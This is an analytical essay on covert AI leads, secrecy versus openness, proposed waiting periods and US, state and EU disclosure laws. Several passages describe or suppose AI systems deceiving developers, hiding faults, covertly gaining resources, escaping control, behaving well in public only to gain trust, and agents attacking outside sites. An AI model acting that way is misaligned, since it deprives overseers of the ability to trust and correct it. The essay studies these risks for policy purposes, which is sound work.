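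The closest the United States and China have come to discussing capabilities is a plan to compare testing methods. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. But a country can explain how it tests its models without revealing the results, or that a particular model exists.

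Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to AI technology, the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI" is Trump's "super intelligence"), and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had said how anyone would monitor compliance.

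The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the summit.

The incident channel could still prevent some dangerous mistakes. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent getting into websites in the other country without permission. The victim might mistake this for an attack if no one explained it. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

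If the American or Chinese government used the channel to admit that its secret model had broken into a foreign network, it would also reveal that the model existed. A government with a covert lead would therefore have to choose between letting its rival suspect an attack and revealing part of that lead.

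## Secrecy or openness as a safety strategy

A company that has pulled ahead in AI may provoke a reaction from rivals if it reveals what it has, but if it keeps its system secret, nobody outside can check whether the system is safe. People who agree that superhuman AI could be catastrophic disagree about which danger is worse, and at least one prominent forecaster has changed position.

### The case for secrecy

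In a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) quotes in part, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that it should share less as it got closer to building AI. He was considering a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump to superhuman AI. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

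The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals would probably do good, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race just as advanced AI arrived. A developer in a tight race may be unable to take any precaution that slows it down. For example, a developer that needs four months to make its system safer can take that time and still finish first if it is six months ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. On this view, a responsible developer with a secret lead can use the extra time to make its system safer.

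Both arguments depend on the developer being more careful than the people it keeps the secret from. Outsiders have little way of checking this.

The reasons companies give today are more limited. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that catch dangerous requests. It also wants to protect its weights from theft and its methods from competitors. These reasons justify restricting who can use a model and hiding how the company made it, but not hiding the model's existence, which Anthropic has disclosed.

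### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo once held a view close to Bostrom's. In the AI Futures Project post on secret AGI, he explains that he used to expect openness to set off an intense race, which would be won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first.

He now thinks that much of this race is happening anyway, and that the Chinese leadership will find out about an American AGI whether or not the American public does. Secrecy would therefore slow rivals less than he had assumed. He also decided that he had oversimplified openness by treating it as a choice between publishing the weights and telling nobody anything.

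He had also put too much trust in the good people. He expects the arrival of AGI to be chaotic enough that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse their power. For instance, they might fear that if they gave it up, they would be put on trial for earlier reckless decisions, and they could then ask their AI how to avoid that.

In Kokotajlo's safety argument, secrecy leaves a few dozen people to judge whether the AI can be trusted. Its developers can fix faults in its goals that show up in its behaviour, but some faults would lead the AI to hide those faults from them. Once the AI is more capable than its developers and has access to everything, one hidden fault could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few. He notes that SpaceX's Starship rockets still blow up, even though the company simulates each launch beforehand using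 well-understood physics. SpaceX's engineers can correct their mistakes and launch another rocket, but AI developers understand their systems far less well and may not get a second attempt.

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the models and criticising the company's case for their safety. The same small group would still make the decisions, but after hearing from a wider range of people. He says he isn't confident in this reasoning, and is even less confident in any particular policy.

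In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focus on how secrecy could affect the balance of power. They note that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the company that automates their work first can keep extending its lead. It then has a reason to release less, and its best systems might only ever be used internally. They warn of an "undetected" accumulation of power that could disrupt democratic institutions. They also describe how an AI covertly pursuing its own goals could gain access and resources while doing the company's research.

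They recommend "targeted transparency". Before using a highly advanced system internally, the company would tell selected people, including government agencies, what the system can do, how it did in tests and what safeguards it has. The government might offer help with energy and security in return. Such disclosure would make it harder for a company to become more powerful than the state unnoticed. It would help much less in Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the company brings in the White House early and the two keep the secret together.

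### What there is to disclose

A company can be open about some things and secretive about others:

| What the holder discloses | What outsiders can do with it | What rivals can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Ask questions and prepare | Learn that the advance is possible |
| Test results | Judge how large the lead is | See which abilities are worth pursuing |
| Safety arguments | Look for mistakes in them | Little, unless the arguments describe methods |
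| Access for researchers | Test the model themselves | Distil the model, if they get access too |
| Algorithms | Examine how the company trained the model | Train a similar model |
| Weights | Study and run the model without permission | Have the model |

The people in this debate mostly agree about the top and bottom of the table. None argues that a company should hide a superhuman model's existence from everyone outside, although Kokotajlo predicts that some leaders will try. They also don't want companies to publish the weights of their most dangerous systems. Kokotajlo's compromise keeps weights away from terrorists, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation. Few want to give away the newest algorithms either.

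Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies promise to post their best internal results on a public leaderboard once their models reach a certain score on agreed benchmarks. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument that the system does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company.

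Amodei would share information with fewer people than Kokotajlo would. Under his plan, companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but show much of the sensitive material only to independent evaluators or regulators, according to a summary in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that evaluators embedded in each company would see its offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. HotAir alleges that the likely evaluators' financial and personal ties to Anthropic are too close for them to be independent. Whether or not this is true, Amodei's plan relies much more than Kokotajlo's on the public trusting a small group of evaluators.

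Embedded evaluators may also see less than the plan calls for. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show that the same difficulty limits what the public sees. Kokotajlo thinks most of the content of safety arguments doesn't help rivals race, but METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic's speed was also the evidence the company considered most useful to competitors.

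### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The one most relevant to covert leads is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei describes a spectrum from routine help, such as AI writing code to filter data, to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between them, he suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

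Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The waiting period would slow the growth of a covert lead without revealing it. But researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. If a company's models improve by 30 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model from 60 days earlier is about 5 points behind, and one from 14 days earlier is about 1 point behind. The wait would matter more if progress sped up to 150 points a year, because the 60-day-old model would then be 25 points behind.

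Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in AI Futures Project's model of AI progress ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, calculated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The two results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both come from the same group's modelling. These delays are all much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped pacing would provide.

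A different objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further than a wait and ban superintelligence outright. A ban would have the same verification problem, because someone would still have to find out what each company had trained.

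An earlier proposal would let a company prove that it had delayed using a new model while revealing very little about it. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights, for each new version of a model. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it would change if the company later substituted a different model. For a fixed number of days after sending the hash, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor would know that the model existed and when the waiting period had started, but the public wouldn't need to know either. The auditor would still need a way to check that the company wasn't secretly using the model for other purposes.

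### Patel's amendment

Two days after Amodei's essay, Dwarkesh Patel proposed making the waiting period public. Under his version, no company could use a model to build its successor until it had offered that model to the public for at least 90 days. He expects this to help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert the public and governments, keep the leading company from gaining too much power, and weaken the race. The company could still take time before release to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so foreign rivals couldn't use it to build their own next model during the wait.

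Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, and he compares keeping it inside the company to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous for the park. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a user make a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model.

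This is convincing for a model that might be disloyal. An AI that hides its reasoning can do more damage by writing its successor's training code than by answering customers. It is less convincing for misuse. An AI that does whatever its user asks may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers but very dangerous with a hundred million strangers, a few of whom will want weapons. A company could reasonably refuse to release such a model and still use it internally.

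AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports Patel, arguing that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. This order helps only if what the company learns from the first risk reduces the second. Millions of users would probably find ordinary faults quickly, but a model that was deliberately deceiving its makers might behave well in public for 90 days and then be allowed to work on its successor.

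The rule would also give companies a new reason to release models, since they couldn't use unreleased ones to make progress. A company that feared losing its lead might decide that a model was safe enough to release despite doubts about it. Amodei's plan would let the government block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, which would reduce this danger if officials were willing to use the power.

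The amendment would shorten the time a company had a model to itself. In the earlier example, a company finished a model in January and released it in May, and imitators matched it four months later, so the company had it to itself for eight months. With a 90-day wait and no duty to publish, it could use the model for research for only five of those months. Under Patel's rule, if it released the model in January, its wait would end in April and imitators would catch up in May, leaving it one month. People who fear a runaway lead will see this as a strength of the rule, but those who want a careful company to stay well ahead will see it as a serious drawback, particularly if foreign imitators don't have to wait.

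Patel thinks the gap between internal and public models will widen without such a rule. One of his reasons is that companies may expect a political backlash if each new release replaces another group of workers, and so may prefer to keep working in private. On the other hand, Dean Ball argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies earn back a significant fraction of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. A company that delays a release loses some of that income, which should keep most companies releasing models for now, though perhaps not one that believed superintelligence was a few months away.

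AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against trying to make AI safer by having regulators hold up public releases. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the decisive mistake happens inside the company, when an AI called Agent-4 builds a disloyal successor. Regulators who waited for that successor's public release would be too late, and delaying the release would widen the gap between what the company had and what everyone else knew about.

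### Do rivals already race flat out?

The damage from an announcement depends on how much faster rivals could go if they tried. If they are six months behind and the news makes them 20% faster, they reach the holder's present position in five months, so the holder loses one month of its lead. If the holder also reveals a method that brings them to twice their original speed, it loses three months.

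Some evidence from 2026 supports Kokotajlo's belief that rivals are already going about as fast as they can. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media attacked the idea as an attempt to hold China back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. DeepSeek's chief executive complained of a chip shortage, which an American announcement would not relieve.

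But the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call, and OpenAI paused its own training that autumn, so companies can evidently go slower than they are able to. ChatGPT is an important precedent for the other side. Anthropic also had an unreleased model in 2022, but OpenAI's public release set off a rush of investment. This is good evidence that a popular product can speed up a race, but weaker evidence that publishing a table of test scores would.

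Readers of Kokotajlo's post argued over the same point. One thought his proposals would greatly help other American companies by showing them which research to pursue, helping them raise money and giving them answers to distil. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors already largely know what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because they have no credible source. If the second reader is right, publishing test results would inform the public much more than it would inform competitors.

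### Do spies already know?

Kokotajlo argues that openness would do little harm because China would probably learn most of the same information through espionage. He expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate the harm. The evidence from leaks and thefts makes his argument fairly plausible for a model's existence and general abilities. The evidence is weaker for methods and weights, since nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights.

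The argument also covers only what a foreign state would learn from disclosure. American companies probably don't spy on each other as effectively as a foreign state does, so a disclosure that told Beijing nothing new could still help an American rival. The argument also becomes weaker as security improves. Secrecy at a company that foreign spies have already penetrated mostly keeps information from its own country, but if the company had kept those spies out, publishing would give them something new.

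### Do outsiders find faults that insiders miss?

Outsiders have found some safety problems. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and Britain's AI Security Institute caught models taking unsanctioned actions in its tests. Mowshowitz adds that companies' published risk reports often contain information that embarrasses the company and alarms others, but he worries that a company could easily game such a report.

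Insiders also find many problems when they look. Anthropic reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Outsiders could hardly have done that without access to the company's systems.

Adding reviewers would help most if they had a real chance of finding the fault. Suppose each team that examines a model has a 10% chance of finding a fault, independently of the others. Three teams inside the company would find it 27% of the time, and adding twenty outside teams would raise that to 91%. If there is also a 50% chance that no existing method can detect the fault, the figures fall to 14% and 46%. The outside teams still more than triple the chance of finding it, but a clean result from all 23 teams would be weak evidence that the model was safe. The outside teams would also need to test the model itself, because teams that all read the same company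 summary would tend to miss the same things.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Anthropic has given up some of its advantage for the sake of caution. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The company has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Diario TI reports that it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move or hire more than 100 others. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

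The sacrifices look smaller given that the most dangerous use of the models is inside the company. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos, and later the unreleased Model 2, in their own work. Holding a model back from customers costs a company sales but doesn't slow its research. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait to achieve more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

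Even a company that used its whole lead for safety work might not have enough time. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks doing so would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead over China could last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, which would require each country to show the other much of what it now hides.

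## What disclosure rules would and would not reveal

Some disclosure about internal models is already compulsory. By December 2026 three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the White House had made voluntary agreements with their developers. Legislators wrote most of these rules with released products in mind, but several also cover models that a company uses only internally.

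### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer releases it, and puts its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

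The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

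Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, because legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that do actual harm, as a California State Assembly list of the amendments confirms. One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

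These definitions are narrow enough that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. The attack caused no reported injuries or damage near $1 billion, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes.

The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can keep quiet about a dangerous internal model but can't publicly deny the danger unless the denial is reasonable and in good faith. A secretive developer with rich investors and few customers might keep its revenue below $500 million, and would then have fewer obligations. It would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to submit summaries, and the act sets civil penalties only for large developers.

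### New York and Illinois

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the quarterly summaries. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. The office that receives the summaries may pass them to other government bodies, whereas California's act expressly allows this only for incident reports and employees' complaints. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

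But the act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. This hardly limits the act for popular released models, which operate everywhere. A model kept inside the company operates only where the company uses it, so a developer with no staff or chips in New York could plausibly avoid the act altogether. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement", but it lists owners, addresses and contacts, not models.

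Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties, which match New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also matches New York's.

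The audits begin only in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules as the duties that start in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the clause on internal-use summaries, so that clause arguably applies from January 2027 too.

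### Which employees can speak, and to whom

California forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. If a worker shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

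The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside those roles who sees what a hidden model can do has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not apply to reports made to journalists, so it would not cover the employee in *AI 2027* who leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain, the lab in that scenario, also gets rid of people it fears might report it, and the provisions only forbid punishing someone for a report already made.

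Illinois protects a similar group of employees and also amends its general Whistleblower Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's act lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the Illinois and New York acts rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

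### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. A 3% fine on that would be about $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

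It is doubtful whether any of this applies to a model that never leaves the company. The act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, and exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble is ambiguous, because one sentence excuses models used for purely internal processes and the next says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The preamble isn't binding, so a company that wanted to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument. The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

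A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model by the time they release it, and they publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce the risk. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one was hurt. This rule is much better than California's for detecting theft, but it probably has the same gap for unreleased models.

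### Washington's voluntary arrangements

Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns AI models that are unusually good at hacking. Under the order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

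Developers may consult the government about models still in development, so the order can cover an internal model if the company volunteers it. But the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they can't be set for a model the company doesn't plan to release. The order also says that it authorises no compulsory licensing or approval. The details of the voluntary scheme were secret at first, and three months after the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the President to publish them.

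The White House accord of 29 September covers more of a company's internal work. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This would include models that they never sell. Each company will have an internal team and an outside auditor check that its controls work.

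Both report to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". A company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty.

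Anthropic also committed in September to host outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This is the only arrangement designed to give outsiders continuous access to unreleased models. Breaking these commitments carries no statutory penalty either, and the evaluators' access has so far been limited.

### Must a listed company tell its investors?

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 also made it subject to the disclosure rules for listed companies. American securities law doesn't generally require such companies to announce everything that would move their share price. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can.

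The stock exchanges tell listed companies to publish important news promptly, but they let a company wait when it has a good business reason. Federal rules list events that a company must report within four business days, and completing a powerful new model isn't one of them.

The law mostly restricts what a company can say. If a filing warns that AI "may one day" do most of the company's research when an internal model already does, investors could argue that the warning is misleading. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because its filings had treated a risk as hypothetical after it had come true. A company selling new shares has to be even more careful, because investors can sue if its prospectus misleads them by leaving out facts.

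This question already matters for Anthropic, but it is not yet urgent. METR's study revealed before the listing that three unreleased models existed, so investors could know there was a gap, though not its size. A later breakthrough unknown to outsiders would be a harder case. Anthropic's regular reports would have to discuss known trends likely to affect its results, and a model about to transform its costs might qualify. But its lawyers would have considerable freedom to describe the trend without describing the model.

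### Agent-2 under these rules

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027. The model triples the company's research pace but might be able to escape. Federal officials see it in February, before China steals the weights. The table assumes that OpenBrain is a large listed company based in California, has signed the Code and the accord, has pledged to host evaluators, and keeps its promises.

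| Rule | What OpenBrain would have to reveal | To whom | When | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal use | A summary of the escape risk | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | About the end of March | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, incidents | Nothing, since the theft injures nobody | – | – | – |
| SB 53, whistleblowers | Nothing, but safety staff may report a danger | State attorney general or federal authorities | At any time | Lawsuits over retaliation |
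| RAISE Act | The same summary, if the model operates partly in New York | New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | About the end of March | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Perhaps the same summary, but no audit until 2028 | Illinois's emergency management agency, in confidence | About the end of March | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably nothing before release | European Commission, if the duty applies | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Up to 3% of turnover |
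| June executive order | Nothing unless OpenBrain volunteers | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before a release | None |
| September accord | Whether its controls work | Its own board | No deadline | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially most of what matters | The evaluators, then perhaps the public | Within weeks, if they have access | None |
| Securities law | Nothing about the model, but possibly the theft | Investors and the public | Four business days after OpenBrain judges the theft important | Fines and lawsuits |

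No rule would make OpenBrain tell the public in January that Agent-2 exists. State officials would probably be the first outsiders OpenBrain was legally required to tell. They would receive a summary about a month after the company told the White House, and by then OpenBrain would have Agent-3.

The evaluators are the most likely to inform the public earlier. METR's study of Anthropic took about 12 weeks from start to publication. If evaluators began on 1 January and worked at the same pace, the public might learn around the end of March that OpenBrain had a strong unreleased model and roughly how fast its research was moving. OpenBrain would have to agree to publish at least as much as Anthropic did.

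The theft could also lead to disclosure, though less obviously, through a rule meant to protect shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2023. It requires listed companies to disclose important cybersecurity incidents, and the loss of a company's best model would surely be one. The US attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds, ordinarily for up to 120 days in all, so a February theft could stay secret until about June. Banking groups have asked the commission to repeal the rule. If it survives, it could reveal the loss before any AI law did.

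These rules would reveal more later in the story. Agent-4 deceives its makers outside any test, which fits the fourth kind of critical safety incident in all three state laws. In New York, OpenBrain would have 72 hours to report the incident once it had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred, and the alignment team's memo could supply those facts. The state might then learn of Agent-4's disloyalty before the newspaper did, though the report would stay confidential.

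### Why so little comes out

The state laws require a developer to publish a report on a model's risks when it deploys the model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Giving someone the model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. OpenBrain could therefore let federal officials test Agent-2 without publishing a report, much as it avoids its agreement with the British AI Security Institute.

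The company has to report dangers but not the size of its lead. An accurate summary would cover Agent-2's ability to escape but could omit the tripled research pace, because faster research is not in itself a catastrophic risk. Officials would then know that the company had a risky model without learning that it was extending its lead over everyone else.

The company also chooses most of the tests. It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses its models and when it considers them dangerous. It must also publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days, which gives the rule some force. But a company that sets a high threshold, or uses tests that miss an ability, can comply and have little to report. The Illinois auditors won't solve this, because they will check whether the company has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework,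 not whether the model is safe. The company may also restrict the auditors' note-taking and redact the published report.

Government work is even easier to hide. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a Pentagon contract that forbade OpenBrain from telling outsiders about Agent-2 could also remove the requirement to file the quarterly summary. All three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also define a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, which leaves out any project that the government runs itself.

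The thresholds leave a smaller gap. The hypothetical 50-megawatt hidden site described earlier, filled with H100 chips, would take about 80 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer could stop just short of that and have nothing to disclose to the states. As algorithms improve, models trained below the threshold will become more capable. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

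A regulator can't easily tell when a company has failed to report a hidden model. If the chance of discovery were one in five, a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $200,000, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every five minutes.

### Would wider duties do harm?

One argument against wider disclosure duties is that each new rule takes time from people who might otherwise be making the models safer. A company may already have to file up to twelve quarterly summaries a year across three states, in addition to its European paperwork. Delay could be a greater burden than the paperwork. The draft federal order provided for 90 days of government access, which is longer than the zero to two months that Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate separated the leading American companies in early 2026.

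The argument that disclosure creates too much paperwork is weak for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the three state laws as substantially harmonised, so a developer could probably send much the same summary to each state. The duties also apply mainly to firms with revenue above $500 million, which already assess their models. The argument that disclosure causes delay is stronger, but it applies only to rules with waiting periods, because a company can otherwise report that it has a model and keep using it the same day.

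The more serious objection is that disclosure could weaken security. California's legislators justified keeping the reports confidential partly by arguing that their release could threaten public safety. Even confidential reports could be stolen from the offices that hold them, and a state emergency office is probably less well defended than an intelligence agency. If 30 officials across three states could read the summaries and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. A report that explained how a model had evaded its monitors could help a thief or another developer's rogue model.

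The facts that would reveal a covert lead, such as a model's completion date and benchmark scores, are much less sensitive than descriptions of the model's weaknesses. It makes sense to keep those descriptions confidential and publish the size of the lead. Present laws mostly keep the descriptions confidential but never require anyone to disclose the size of the lead.

New York could try this without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the office could propose that developers publish when they finished their best internal model and how its scores compare with their best public model's. Companies would probably challenge such a rule in court, and a developer that kept the model out of New York could still ignore it.
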